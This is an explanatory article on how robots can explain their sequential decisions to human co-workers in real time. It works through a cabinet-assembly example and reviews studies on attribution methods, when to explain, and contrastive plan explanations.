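# Real-time explanation of robots' sequential decisions to the people they work with

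## How explaining a series of decisions differs from explaining a classification

A robot that shares a task with a person makes choices that affect when the person can work and what they can do next. Real-time explanation gives the person the reasons for those choices during the task. It is part of explainable AI, which tries to make the output of AI systems understandable to their users. It also draws on robotics, automated planning and the psychology of how people explain things to one another. Most well-known methods in explainable AI come from work on classifiers. A classifier takes one input, such as a photograph, and returns one label, such as "cat", and the usual explanation marks the parts of the photograph that led to the label.

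A robot's decisions are related to one another in a way that classification labels are not. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, use the term "sequential decisions" for related choices that an agent makes over time in pursuit of a goal, a reward or a low cost, where earlier choices, current observations or expected future states may influence each choice. Their overview grew out of a September 2024 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. Their seminar report, *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, shows that the participants started from different definitions. The roboticists stressed that each decision affects later states, while the cognitive scientists pointed out that some sequential tasks may involve no decision at all.

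A robot's sequential decisions usually take the form of a plan or a policy. A plan is an ordered list of actions meant to reach a goal. A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action, or sometimes a probability for each possible action, in every situation it may meet. Engineers can write a policy by hand, compute it from a model of the task, or let the robot learn it by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. The policy's input is a description of the situation, called the state, and the separate pieces of that description are called features.

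### A cabinet, a robot and a queue

To illustrate the difference, suppose a robot must bring panels and screws to a co-worker who is building a cabinet, in separate trips of 4 minutes each. The co-worker can start once the panels arrive and needs the screws 6 minutes later. A queue is about to form at the screw store, and it will add 10 minutes to any screw trip that starts after minute 3. The robot's goal is to minimize the co-worker's idle time.

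If the robot fetches the panels first, they arrive at minute 4. It then leaves for the screws, has to queue, and returns at minute 18. The person waits 4 minutes for the panels, works for 6, and waits another 8 for the screws, a total of 12 idle minutes. If the robot fetches the screws first, it gets there before the queue and brings the panels at minute 8. The person waits 8 minutes and then works without a break.

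| Order of trips | Panels arrive | Screws arrive | Idle time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels first, with the queue | minute 4 | minute 18 | 4 + 8 = 12 minutes |
| Screws first, with the queue | minute 8 | minute 4 | 8 minutes |
| Panels first, as the co-worker imagines it | minute 4 | minute 8 | 4 minutes |
| Screws first, as the co-worker imagines it | minute 8 | minute 4 | 8 minutes |

The robot has a forecast of the queue and sets off for the screws first. Its co-worker doesn't know about the queue. In the person's model, meaning what the co-worker believes about the task and about what the robot can and will do, taking the panels first would mean 4 idle minutes and taking the screws first would mean 8. The robot therefore seems to the co-worker to be wasting 4 minutes, although its choice saves 4.

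### What feature attribution gives, and what it leaves out

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to one output. For images, the result is a saliency map, a picture with the influential regions highlighted. For inputs made up of separate facts, many researchers use the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory that treats features as players joining a team one after another. A feature's score is the average change in the output when it joins, taken over every possible order of joining. For example, if a parliament has parties of 49, 49 and 2 members and a motion needs 51 votes to pass, each party scores one third, because any two parties can pass a motion together and none can pass one alone.

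Suppose that a queue forms on half of the cabinet robot's jobs. The robot's policy is to fetch the screws first if the forecast shows a queue and the panels first if it does not, then fetch whatever is missing. The policy uses two features, the forecast and the contents of the bench. To score them, we must decide what the robot would do if it did not know one of them. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) average the policy's action probabilities over the states that the robot actually visits and that match the features it does know.

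With both features known, the probability of fetching screws at the start is 1. If the robot knows only that a queue is coming, the probability is 0.5, because on such jobs it makes one trip for screws and one for panels. If it knows only that the bench is empty, the probability is also 0.5, because half of all jobs begin with screws. With neither feature known, it is still 0.5. The queue forecast therefore scores ½ × [(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.25, and so does the empty bench.

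So the co-worker would learn that the forecast and the empty bench mattered equally. This is true of the policy, and the word "queue" might prompt a quick listener to think further. But the scores leave out the 10-minute delay, the second trip, the comparison of 12 idle minutes with 8, and the robot's goal of keeping the person busy. *Bridging the Gap* (2020) makes the general point that people who watch a sequence tend to ask why the system took one course of action instead of another. Answering them takes a contrastive explanation, which needs the rejected course as well as the chosen one.

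Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with a small grid world. An agent must pick up a key, carry it to the lock of the same colour and avoid patches of ice that carry a small risk of a large penalty. If someone asks why the agent moved right, a good answer may be that it picked up the blue key earlier, that it is heading for the blue lock, or that it values speed over safety. A saliency map can miss these reasons because it covers only the current grid.

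Beechey and colleagues solve part of this problem by computing separate scores for an agent's behaviour and its outcomes. In their example, a car turns right at a junction because a road sign points right, although the left-hand route is equally long. The sign gets credit for the turn but none for the length of the journey. In the cabinet example, their outcome scores would be measured in idle minutes. With both features known, the wait is 8 minutes. With either one missing, the robot picks a load at random and the expected wait is 10 minutes, the mean of 8 and 12. Each feature therefore gets credit for 1 of the 2 minutes saved. This is an advance because the score now accounts for future consequences, in a unit that the co-worker cares about. However, it still compares the robot's choice with a random one, whereas the co-worker wants a comparison with choosing panels first.

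The scores also depend on the assumption about missing features, which can't be inferred from the robot's behaviour. Beechey and colleagues describe two cars that both turn right at the sign. The first uses only the arrow and guesses without it. The second can also work out the turn from the distance on the sign. The arrow scores 0.5 for the first car and 0.25 for the second, though an onlooker would see no difference. Blanking out a feature is riskier still. *ReShap* (2026) warns that it may create states unlike any the policy has encountered, and so produce unreliable scores. An example would be a cabinet job at minute 0 with the panels already on the bench.

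Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about game-playing agents that 11 papers had based on saliency maps, and found that only 3 had additional experimental support. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure, which suggests that the agent uses the score to choose its moves. To test this, the researchers froze the score, randomised it, reset it at intervals or made it count down. The agent's results worsened by differing amounts while the maps stayed much the same, so an observer could not have predicted from the maps how well the agent would play. The tests show that saliency maps can mislead, but they covered only two games and one type of trained network, so they do not establish how often this happens.

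Studies with people suggest that attribution is more useful for spotting when an agent relies on a wrong cue than for predicting what it will do. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), participants watched two agents play Breakout, one of which had learned to rely on hint pixels that the researchers had added to the screen. With saliency maps in view, 67.7% of respondents identified the hint pixels as that agent's main cue. But *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) found that saliency maps were no better than plain screenshots at helping people predict an agent's behavior. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested 124 people on a simple strategy game. Participants understood the agent significantly better than the control group only if they saw both saliency maps and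 bars showing which kinds of reward the agent expected. The bars gave them some information about the future that saliency maps lack.

### How classifiers came to dominate

Explanations of extended activity are older than the present interest in classifiers. Some early expert systems, which used hand-written rules, explained their conclusions by replaying their chains of reasoning. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, judge that this fell short of what users needed, since a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, credit Johnson in 1994 and van Lent and colleagues in 2004 with simulated soldiers and pilots that recorded their decisions during a mission and gave reasons on request. Machine-learned models that nobody could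 interpret came later, and in May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme to explain them. Baier and colleagues trace much of the modern field's identity to that programme and its emphasis on classifiers. But of the 11 teams that developed systems, Gunning and Aha count five that worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomous systems and three on both. Even the work on autonomy was meant for review after the mission, to help an operator decide which tasks to delegate next time. The programme later moved towards decision-making, as *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (2020) recounts, but researchers have been slow to follow. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists just 13 works under methods that explain sequences.

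### Is a classification just a one-step sequence?

A sceptic could argue that explaining a sequence of decisions only means explaining several classifications in turn, and so needs no new methods. Gajcin and Dusparic grant that a policy, which maps features to an action, is identical at a high level to a classifier, which maps them to a label. They also grant that tools such as saliency maps transfer easily to the choice of a single action. Baier and colleagues concede that any single decision is trivially a sequential one, so a classification could be treated as a sequence of length one.

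If a policy depends only on the current state, nothing outside that state can affect the action directly, so attribution covers every immediate cause. But attribution cannot explain why the policy contains this rule and not another. The cabinet robot responds to "queue forecast, bench empty" with "fetch screws" because of what would happen between minutes 4 and 18 under the opposite rule, and those minutes are not in its input. If the screws were already on the bench, only one trip would remain, and the robot would fetch the panels without anyone wondering why. A method that is adequate for a single step can therefore miss what the next step introduces.

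The boundary between a series of decisions and a classification is less clear. One group in Baier and colleagues' seminar report proposed that a problem counts as sequential only if the environment has a state that matters. This would exclude a gambler who faces slot machines with fixed odds but include one who must track odds that drift over time. The same report mentions a doctor who receives a succession of automated diagnoses from different parts of an MRI scan. The doctor may want an explanation of the whole series, although the system has no policy or reward. The participants did not expect their categories to be perfect. A robot that serves a bench clearly makes sequential decisions by any of these standards, since its first trip determines when the second can start.

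### What else there is to explain

Baier and colleagues write that an explanation may be about three things: the sequence of decisions and the factors behind it, the algorithm that produced the sequence, or the environment as the agent represents it. In the cabinet example, an explanation of the sequence would be that the screws come first to beat the queue. An explanation of the algorithm would describe how the robot generated and compared both orders, which may interest the engineer who maintains it but is of little use to the co-worker at the bench. The co-worker is mistaken about the environment, and one fact about the screw store would correct the mistake. Correcting beliefs in this way is a separate method called model reconciliation. Real tasks are usually longer than this one. Even a simple plan may have hundreds or thousands of steps, which makes it hard to convey what the robot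 intends to do, let alone why.

Goals vary more in sequential decisions than in classification. A robot may have to reach a particular end state, collect as much reward as possible, or satisfy a condition throughout the task, such as never blocking an aisle. Baier and colleagues note that explaining the objective can be a challenge in itself. Explaining it can also resolve a disagreement about whether the robot chose correctly. If the robot's goal were to get its co-worker started as early as possible, panels first would be the right choice even with the queue, because work would begin at minute 4 instead of minute 8. Someone who assumes that goal will still think the robot has made a mistake, even after hearing about the queue.

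The purpose of the explanation varies too. Developers of classifiers tend to assume the aim is to show which features mattered. A robot in a team might explain itself to improve cooperation, or to challenge a person who is about to make an error. At minute 0 the cabinet robot could tell its co-worker that the panels will arrive at minute 8, so that the person can do something else until then. A supervisor considering whether to move the screw store would want to hear about the 10-minute delay.

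A classifier's designer can attach an explanation to every label, but a robot's explanations compete with its other actions for time. Baier and colleagues observe that a robot can plan communication as one of its actions, in which case it also decides when to speak.

Finally, a robot decides at one time and acts at another, and the world may change in between. Its plan consists mostly of predictions about how its actions will change the world, which a classifier does not make about its labels, and the model behind those predictions may be incomplete. The queue may fail to form, or a colleague may drop off the panels at minute 2, and the robot then has to explain an unforeseen event or a change of plan. Langley and colleagues therefore require an explainable agent to report the alternatives it considered, why it rejected them, how events diverged from its plan, and how it adapted. The agent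 must store the alternatives when it weighs them, because its action alone does not show what they were.

### A listener with work to do

Langley and colleagues set joint activity aside and consider a robot that carries out a mission with little or no contact, then explains itself at a debriefing. They consider this far harder than explaining individual choices as they arise. They may well be right about the burden on memory, but unlike a robot working at a bench, a robot at a debriefing has an attentive audience and no deadline.

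A working group in Baier and colleagues' seminar report observes that people want information but can process only so much of it, and concludes that a system should explain only when the benefit outweighs the burden. For a busy co-worker, that burden changes during the task. Until minute 8, the cabinet-builder is waiting and can listen for a minute with little disruption. After that, listening interrupts the assembly and may delay the cabinet.

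The co-worker can also intervene. An analyst who distrusts a label can ignore it and move on to the next item, but a person who distrusts the robot's first trip can redirect the robot, which changes everything that follows. Calling it back at minute 0 to fetch the panels would be sensible given what the person believes, but it would raise the idle time from 8 minutes to 12, so an explanation that prevents the order would save 4 minutes.

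The explanation loses this value quickly. Suppose the co-worker has already sent the robot for the panels, every trip starts at the bench, and turning back takes as long as the way out. If the co-worker learns of the queue after 1 minute, the robot can be back at minute 2 and leave for the screws in time. The panels then arrive at minute 10 instead of minute 12. If the co-worker learns of it after 1.5 minutes, the robot leaves again at minute 3, just ahead of the queue, and the explanation saves 1 minute. At minute 2, the explanation is still correct, but the robot can no longer beat the queue by turning back.

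## Deciding what needs explaining, and when to speak

A robot that serves a bench can't explain everything it does, so it has to pick out the decisions its co-worker will want reasons for. The questions people ask are one place to start. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,893 questions about household robots from 100 people. The participants watched short videos of robots doing chores, such as unloading a dryer, and read reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. They wrote questions about what they had seen or read, and others they thought such a robot should be able to answer. They also rated how important it was to them that a robot could answer each question, from 1 to 5.

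The researchers sorted the questions into 12 categories. The largest, with 21.4% of the questions, covered how the robot had carried out the task, for example "Did you power off the washing machine?" The next largest were the robot's abilities (12.6%), its assessment of its own work (10.7%) and why-questions (9.8%).

The ranking by importance was quite different. Questions about potential problems made up only 6.1% of the total but had the highest average rating, 4.01. They cover hypothetical cases, such as the robot dropping a piece of clothing, and how the robot makes sure its work is correct. Why-questions, which researchers in this field have studied most, averaged 3.58. Only questions about the robot's beliefs, feelings and opinions rated lower, at 3.53. But the averages span only about half a point, and participants rated only the questions they had thought of themselves, so a low average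 doesn't mean that people can do without the answer.

Participants who were new to robots asked more about facts: 23.3% of their questions were about details of the task and 9.8% were about the state of the surroundings, compared with 15.7% and 3.1% for participants with more experience. The experienced participants asked more about potential problems and how the robot had reached its decisions.

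None of the participants worked with a robot, and the people in the videos mostly just watched or took an object from it. This probably distorts the frequencies. Only 29 of the 1,893 questions were about what the robot would do next and 86 were about how long something takes, but a person waiting for cabinet panels would want to know both. Questions about task details made up 36% of those that followed a written report but only 16% of those that followed a video, presumably because viewers had already seen the details. This difference may carry over better to work with a robot, because a co-worker who can't see the screw store is in much the same position as someone reading a report.

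### Surprise as a trigger

The low rating for why-questions seems to conflict with an earlier study from the same group. In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), 186 people watched 16 videos and indicated how they would like the robot to respond afterwards. The videos, listed in *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses* (Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues, 2024), comprise four of the robot succeeding and two each of errors, inabilities, uncertainty, suboptimal choices, breaches of social norms and unforeseen circumstances. Explaining why the robot had acted as it did was among the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except ordinary success. Apologies and requests for help suited far fewer situations.

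The two results are compatible if people want reasons mainly when something looks wrong. The videos in the question dataset came from public demonstrations, which tend to show robots completing their tasks, so viewers had little cause to ask why.

Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, tested whether people are more likely to want an explanation when they are more surprised. They gave 33 people a picture of a kitchen robot and short descriptions of it doing something unexpected. For each scenario, participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Across 120 responses, each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.30 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). At that rate, if half of people want an explanation at one level of surprise, about 77% want one at the next. The interval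 is probably too narrow, because each person answered several times and the published model has no term for differences between people, but surprise would be a useful signal even at the lower end.

Participants also rated six kinds of explanation for usefulness. The examples below translate each kind to the cabinet robot.

| Content | Example for the cabinet robot | Mean rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
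| Key contextual factors | "A queue is about to form at the screw store, so I'm going there first." | 4.38 |
| Key factors and a redundant action | The same, plus "Then I'll put the screws on the bench." | 4.06 |
| Extensive beliefs | "A queue is about to form, the panels are in stock, the bench is empty and the aisle is clear." | 3.88 |
| Extensive intentions | "I'll drive to the screw store, pick up the screws, drive back and unload them." | 3.34 |
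| High-level goal | "I'm helping you to build the cabinet." | 1.59 |
| The action alone | "I'm going to the screw store." | 1.53 |

The two lowest-rated kinds give almost no new information to the co-worker, who can see where the robot is heading and knows what the job is. Ratings of the other four fall as the relevant fact gets harder to find. The participants read at leisure, so the ratings may understate how much a long explanation would bother someone holding a panel in place.

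### Two algorithms and a closed dishwasher

Wang and colleagues turned these findings into two algorithms, one to decide when to explain and one to decide what to include. The algorithms are for robots with a belief-desire-intention architecture, a common design in which the software stores beliefs about the world, goals, and the plans the robot has committed to. Each plan in the robot's library has an event that triggers it, context conditions that must hold before the robot adopts it, and a list of steps. A step can be a single action or a smaller plan.

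In the running example, a person tells the robot to put some dirty cups into the dishwasher. The cups are on a table closer to the robot than the dishwasher, so the person expects the robot to collect them first. Instead, it drives to the dishwasher and opens the door.

The timing algorithm uses a table that gives, for every action *a*, the set N(*a*) of actions the person would expect to follow it. When the robot adopts a plan, it goes through the steps in pairs. If the second action in a pair is not in the first action's set, the robot marks the second action for explanation and adds it to that set.

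Suppose the robot has just accepted an order, and the only action expected to follow is driving to the table. If it drives to the dishwasher instead, it explains the action and adds the pair to its list of expected pairs. The next time, it makes the same trip without explaining. If a programmer has already listed opening the door after driving to the dishwasher, the robot doesn't explain that either. If the list starts empty, the robot explains every new pair of actions once. It can also keep a separate list for each person, since someone who didn't hear the order may be puzzled by actions that make sense to the person who gave it.

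The published loop compares actions only within a single plan, so it never checks the plan's first action. To detect a surprising first action, such as the trip to the dishwasher, the robot must also store the last action it took before the plan began.

To explain a surprising action, the robot gathers the context conditions of the current plan and of the larger plans that contain it. In the example, the smaller plan is to open the dishwasher if needed, the larger one is to store a used cup, and the key condition is that the door is closed. The robot then looks ahead from the surprising action to find the first action that would change any of these conditions. Driving to the dishwasher doesn't change whether the door is closed, but opening the door does, so the search stops there. The explanation consists of the conditions and the actions up to that point, which the robot can express as "The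 dishwasher is closed, so I'm going over to open it." If no action changes a condition, the robot lists the rest of the plan.

The published pseudocode gathers conditions only from the larger plans, whereas the procedure described in the accompanying text also gathers them from the action's own plan. If the closed door is a condition of that smaller plan, as the plan's name suggests, the pseudocode would miss the one fact the person needs.

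Even the full version may not answer the person's question. Someone who expected the robot to fetch the cups from the table first can now see that the dishwasher door needs opening, but not why it needs opening first. The robot can't open the door while it is holding cups. The software stores this restriction as a precondition of the action, separately from the context conditions of plans, so the algorithm would not collect it.

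The table of expected actions takes no account of circumstances. Suppose the cabinet robot explains that it is going to the screw store first because of a queue, and a month later goes there first because the panels have run out. The pair of actions is now familiar, so the robot keeps quiet although the reason is new. The table also can't flag something that fails to happen, or a long series of steps in which each pair is ordinary but the overall order is odd. The robot adds a pair after one explanation, whether or not anyone was listening. It also treats a harmless detour the same as a choice that might lead someone to give a harmful order. Wang and colleagues demonstrated the algorithms in a simulated household but did not test them with people.

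Another approach is to watch the person for signs of confusion. *Predicting When and What to Explain From Multimodal Eye Tracking* trained classifiers on gaze and task data from people cooking with an artificial partner in a virtual kitchen. The classifiers predicted when the person was confused or the partner was making an error. Predictions were best when they were updated often, using the most recent 3 to 5 seconds of data, and gaze contributed more to them than task data. This method could detect confusion that no table would predict, but only after the confusion has begun.

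### Explaining always, on request or never

A designer could avoid these predictions by having the robot explain every departure from the plan, or wait for questions. *Towards Human–Robot Teaming* (Chiou, Demir and colleagues, 2021) compared both strategies in a search-and-rescue task built in Minecraft. Sixty participants followed a remote robot's video feed and marked victims and structural damage on a map. A trained researcher secretly controlled the robot. Blocked rooms and new openings in the walls gave the robot reasons to leave the agreed route.

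The robot explained these changes to one group without being asked, and to another only on request. A third group also got explanations only on request, but first had a training session in which they practised starting the conversation themselves. The robot gave the remaining group status updates but refused to explain anything.

The strategy had no significant overall effect on the number of victims people identified, the accuracy of their maps, their workload or their trust in the robot. Participants who always got explanations drew more accurate maps than those trained to ask questions (p = 0.020), but this was one of six possible comparisons between groups, and the overall test for map accuracy was not significant (p = 0.136). Chiou and colleagues recommend that robots both volunteer explanations and answer questions, though their data support this only weakly.

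The experiment doesn't show that explanations are useless either. Each group had only 15 people, and the researcher playing the robot volunteered different amounts of other information to different groups, which makes them harder to compare. Participants could also often see on the video feed why the robot had turned aside. The cabinet builder can't see the screw store, so an explanation could matter more there.

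The clearest lesson is that if a robot explains its reasons only on request, people may not ask for them. In pilot tests, most people didn't ask the robot for information, which is why the researchers added the group with extra training. That group did ask more questions, but mostly about the robot's location and progress, not its reasons. Asking also takes effort. Chiou and colleagues count five steps: working out what one needs to know, forming the question, sending it, watching for a reply and taking it in. When the robot volunteers an explanation, a person needs only the last two. People also ask for a reason only if they suspect there is one, so a co-worker who has never heard of the queue may simply order the robot to fetch the panels.

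### When advice needs justifying

In *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues developed a rule for robots that give advice. The rule takes account of how far the person's expectations have drifted from the robot's. In their test game, a player hunts for treasure in a maze while drones with unreliable sensors recommend where to go and dig. The recommendations change as new readings come in. In *Explainable Guidance and Justification for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams*, Luebbers and Hayes (2024) report that such sudden changes confused and frustrated people in an earlier experiment.

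The rule uses two measures of disagreement. The first, D, is the difference between the reward that the system expects from its own recommended plan and the reward that the person expects from the plan they have in mind. The second, T, measures how far the two routes diverge. Every square that lies on only one of the routes adds to T, and squares near the player add more. The value of a justification is then

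V = max(αD, βT, γD + κT),

where the designer sets the four weights. The system offers a justification if V is greater than a cost C, which stands for the interruption and for the risk that people stop paying attention to frequent messages. Since the system can't observe the person's plan, it assumes that the person still intends to follow the last recommendation they received.

In the cabinet example, the robot expects 8 idle minutes from fetching the screws first, and the co-worker expects 4 from fetching the panels first, so D is 4 minutes. Here D equals the time lost to the misunderstanding, but it doesn't always. If the co-worker also believed that each trip takes 7 minutes instead of 4, they would expect 8 idle minutes with panels first and 14 with screws first. D would then be zero, because both sides predict 8 minutes for the plan they prefer, and only T would reveal the disagreement.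 Yet the co-worker would be even more opposed to the robot's choice, and overruling it would still waste 4 minutes.

To test the timing, Luebbers and colleagues showed videos of the game to 10 graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction. The students rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how useful a justification would be at each point where one could appear. Ratings averaged 4.16 at the moments the rule selected, 2.74 at regular intervals of four turns, and 2.34 across every turn. The rule and the regular schedule both produced five justifications in 21 turns, so the difference in their ratings came from the choice of moments. However, the students were experts judging a recording and had no task of their own to do.

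A second experiment suggests how much time people need to take in a justification. Ninety-one people played the game online, and the same rule decided when to show a justification to those who received them. Some players saw a comparison of outcomes, such as how many moves each route would take to reach a treasure. Others saw a map of how the estimated chances of finding treasure had changed. Players who saw outcomes followed 83.1% of all recommendations, compared with 73.0% for those who saw the map and 70.5% for those who got no justification. On turns with a justification, players who saw outcomes took 1.70 seconds to move, and those who saw the map took 2.93 seconds. Players without justifications took 1.85 seconds at the corresponding points.

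Yet players rated the map as easier to interpret and more informative. This makes it harder to interpret the usefulness scores that Wang and colleagues collected, in which contextual facts scored highest. People may prefer to hear about the queue, but they could act faster on a comparison such as "8 idle minutes this way, 12 the other". The players who followed more advice also found more treasure, because the advice was good. Luebbers and colleagues warn that outcome comparisons could make people rely too much on a less competent robot, and recommend showing the environment when the person's judgement is likely to be better.

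### Before the action or after it

Explanations seem to work better before an action than after it. *Explainable robotic systems* (2020) reports a study of automated driving in which Haspiel and colleagues compared giving no explanation with explaining an action 7 seconds before it, 1 second before it or 7 seconds after it. Earlier explanations led to better understanding. LeMasurier (2024) compares robots that predict a problem and explain it in advance with robots that explain it once it has happened. Participants found the advance explanations more timely and easier to understand.

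Speaking early matters most when the person is about to do something that can't be undone. *Autonomous Policy Explanations for Effective Human-Machine Teaming* (Tabrez, 2024) describes a colour-based sudoku game that people played with a robot arm. When the robot justified its interventions by explaining the mistake the player was about to make, the rate of irreversible mistakes was 20%, compared with 80% without a justification.

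But the earliest moment may be a bad time for the listener. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) suggests waiting if the person is busy with something important. It also proposes making explanation one of the robot's actions, so that an ordinary learning algorithm can learn when to explain. A robot with a lot to explain can also split the explanation and give each part at a different point in the task. In each case, the robot or its designer needs a way to weigh the benefits of speaking against the drawbacks.

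### What a ten-second explanation has to save

For the cabinet robot, we can measure both sides of this comparison in seconds. Suppose the robot turns towards the screw store without a word and, with probability *p*, its co-worker orders it to fetch the panels first. The order raises the idle time from 8 minutes to 12, a loss of 240 seconds. An explanation before departure takes 10 seconds and always prevents the order, so it saves 240 × *p* seconds on average. The robot should therefore explain if *p* is greater than 10/240, or about 4%.

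The calculation assumes that the robot must stand still while it speaks, so everything arrives 10 seconds late. The robot can still beat the queue, because it can leave as late as minute 3. If it can talk while driving off, the explanation takes up almost no working time, since the co-worker has no panels to work on yet. Once assembly has begun, the person may also need time to find their place again after an interruption, which raises the threshold.

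It also assumes that the explanation always works. More generally, let *p*₀ be the probability of the order if the robot stays silent, *p*₁ the probability if it explains, *L* the loss and *c* the cost of explaining. The robot should explain if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *c*.

If the explanation prevents only half of the orders, the threshold doubles to about 8%. If it draws attention to a choice the person would otherwise have ignored, *p*₁ could be higher than *p*₀, and by this measure the robot would do better to say nothing.

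The forecast may also be wrong. Without a queue, fetching the panels first would mean 4 idle minutes instead of 8, so the co-worker's order would save 4 minutes. If the forecast is wrong a quarter of the time, overruling the robot loses 4 minutes on three jobs out of four and saves 4 on the other, an average loss of 2 minutes. The threshold rises to about 8% again. This is also a reason to mention the queue as well as the predicted idle time, because a co-worker who knows that the screw store has just opened a second counter can then correct the robot.

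The rule leaves out some benefits. A co-worker who knows that the panels will arrive at minute 8 can do something else until then, and one who has learned about queues may not need the explanation next week, so 4% is probably too strict a threshold for a new co-worker.

The methods above supply different parts of the calculation. The table of expected actions can be used to estimate *p*₀ roughly, because people are more likely to question or overrule actions that surprise them. The rule for justifying advice adds D, a measure of how much is at stake, although D can be a poor substitute for the actual loss.

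### Signs of speaking too often or too late

Over-explaining is easy to miss because each message is so short. If the cabinet robot spends 10 seconds explaining each of its two trips on every job, the explanations take 4 minutes over 12 jobs, as much time as a single mistaken order would waste. The demand on people's attention may be a bigger problem. Luebbers and colleagues cite research showing that people respond less to explanations as they hear more of them, and that frequent questions from a robot irritate them. To detect over-explaining, a designer could look for people who start talking over the robot, mute it, or ask about something it has just told them, and for types of explanation that make no difference to what people do.

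The most direct test is to leave out the explanation on a random selection of trips and count how often the co-worker steps in. Even if the co-worker never does, it takes about 72 silent trips to be 95% confident that the true intervention rate is below 4%. This assumes the trips are independent, which becomes less true as the co-worker gets to know the robot. Until the robot has such a record, explaining is the safer choice whenever silence could do much more harm than speaking.

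A late explanation, by contrast, comes after the order or question. Once the cabinet robot has set off for the panels, each second of delay wastes two, because the robot also has to drive back. A gaze detector that needs 5 seconds to recognise confusion would therefore reduce the possible saving by 10 seconds, which is tolerable unless the robot is about to lose its chance to beat the queue. Logging when each explanation ended, and the last moment the robot could still have changed course, would show how many explanations came too late to help.

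## Finding the reasons in the robot's plan or policy

To explain an action, a robot needs a true reason for it, and where it can find one depends on how it makes decisions. A robot with a planner has a model of the task that lists the possible actions, the conditions each requires and the changes each makes. A robot with a learned policy may have only a neural network that scores actions. Researchers have developed four main ways to extract reasons from planners and policies. These methods suit different questions, so a robot may need more than one.

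### What an action makes possible

Many actions are in a plan only because later ones depend on them. A causal link joins two actions when the first brings about a condition that the second requires. To explain an action, the robot follows these links from that action to the goal. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, count this among the best-known ways to explain why a plan contains an action. The original method had no rule for choosing which links to mention, but later work has shown how to shorten the explanation.

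*Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (2020) describes how a robot can find these links. In its example, a robot has to pick up an orange block that lies under a blue one. It picks up the blue block, puts it down and then picks up the orange block. If asked why it picked up the blue block, the robot looks for rules that could have prevented its later actions, and finds one against picking up a block that has another on top. Its record of the world shows that the orange block was under the blue one before the action but not after it, so the robot gives this as its reason. If asked why it did not take some other action, it looks for a rule that forbade that action, such as one against putting a block down on an irregular surface.

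The search is fast because the robot only has to read through a finished plan. A plan with 1,000 actions and five conditions for each has 5,000 conditions to check. But the search needs a complete list of conditions. If an action fails unexpectedly, the robot in the 2020 work can simulate the action from different starting situations to find which condition was missing.

Causal links can also show that the robot in the dishwasher example needs an empty gripper to open the door, a fact that the algorithm from Wang and colleagues missed.

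Causal links are less helpful at the cabinet bench, where they can explain why the robot is fetching the screws but not why it is fetching them first. The robot could say, "I'm fetching the screws because you'll need them to join the panels," but this would be equally true if it fetched the panels first, because both orders have the same causal links. The queue does not change those links, because it makes a trip slower but not impossible.

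*Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether neural networks can identify causal links from video. For full credit, a model must name a real effect of one step and the key condition for the next, and explain how the effect satisfies the condition. Saying only that one step followed the other isn't enough. Designers could hold a robot's explanations to the same standard.

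### Planning the co-worker's alternative

To answer "Why not the panels first?", the robot has to work out what would have happened if it had started with the panels. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) turn the person's alternative into a constraint, plan again and compare the two plans. They chose this approach after collecting 168 questions from 15 people who had watched three planning scenarios. There were 157 why-questions, and 151 contrasted part of the plan with an alternative that the method can handle. Why-questions made up less than a tenth of the household questions that Wachowiak and colleagues collected. The share was probably higher in Krarup and colleagues' study because the participants already knew how the task worked and had a plan to criticise.

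For the cabinet robot, the procedure would be as follows:

1. The co-worker asks why the robot isn't fetching the panels first.
2. The software translates the question into a constraint: the trip for panels must come before the trip for screws.
3. It adds the constraint to a copy of the task model.
4. The robot's usual planner finds a plan for the copy.
5. The software checks this plan against the original model and shows both plans with the differences highlighted.

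The comparison shows that the robot's plan has 8 idle minutes and the alternative has 12. It also shows a 14-minute trip for screws, which gives the co-worker a reason to ask about the delay.

The planner doesn't have to change. To force an action into a certain period, the software replaces it with a version that requires a new fact, "allowed", and makes this fact true only during that period. It also adds "this action has been done" to the goal, so the planner can't reach the goal without using the action at the right time. The robot doesn't need to know what the person believes, but both must use the same names for the actions and objects.

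In Krarup and colleagues' warehouse example, one robot prepares a shelf at minute 8 for a pallet that another robot delivers at about minute 20. Someone asks why the first robot doesn't prepare the shelf at least 8 minutes later. In a new plan that meets this constraint, the first robot prepares the shelf at minute 17 but then blocks the other robot's way, and the delivery finishes 7.5 minutes late. The constraint allowed a start at minute 16, so about a minute of the delay seems to come from the planner and not from the person's suggestion.

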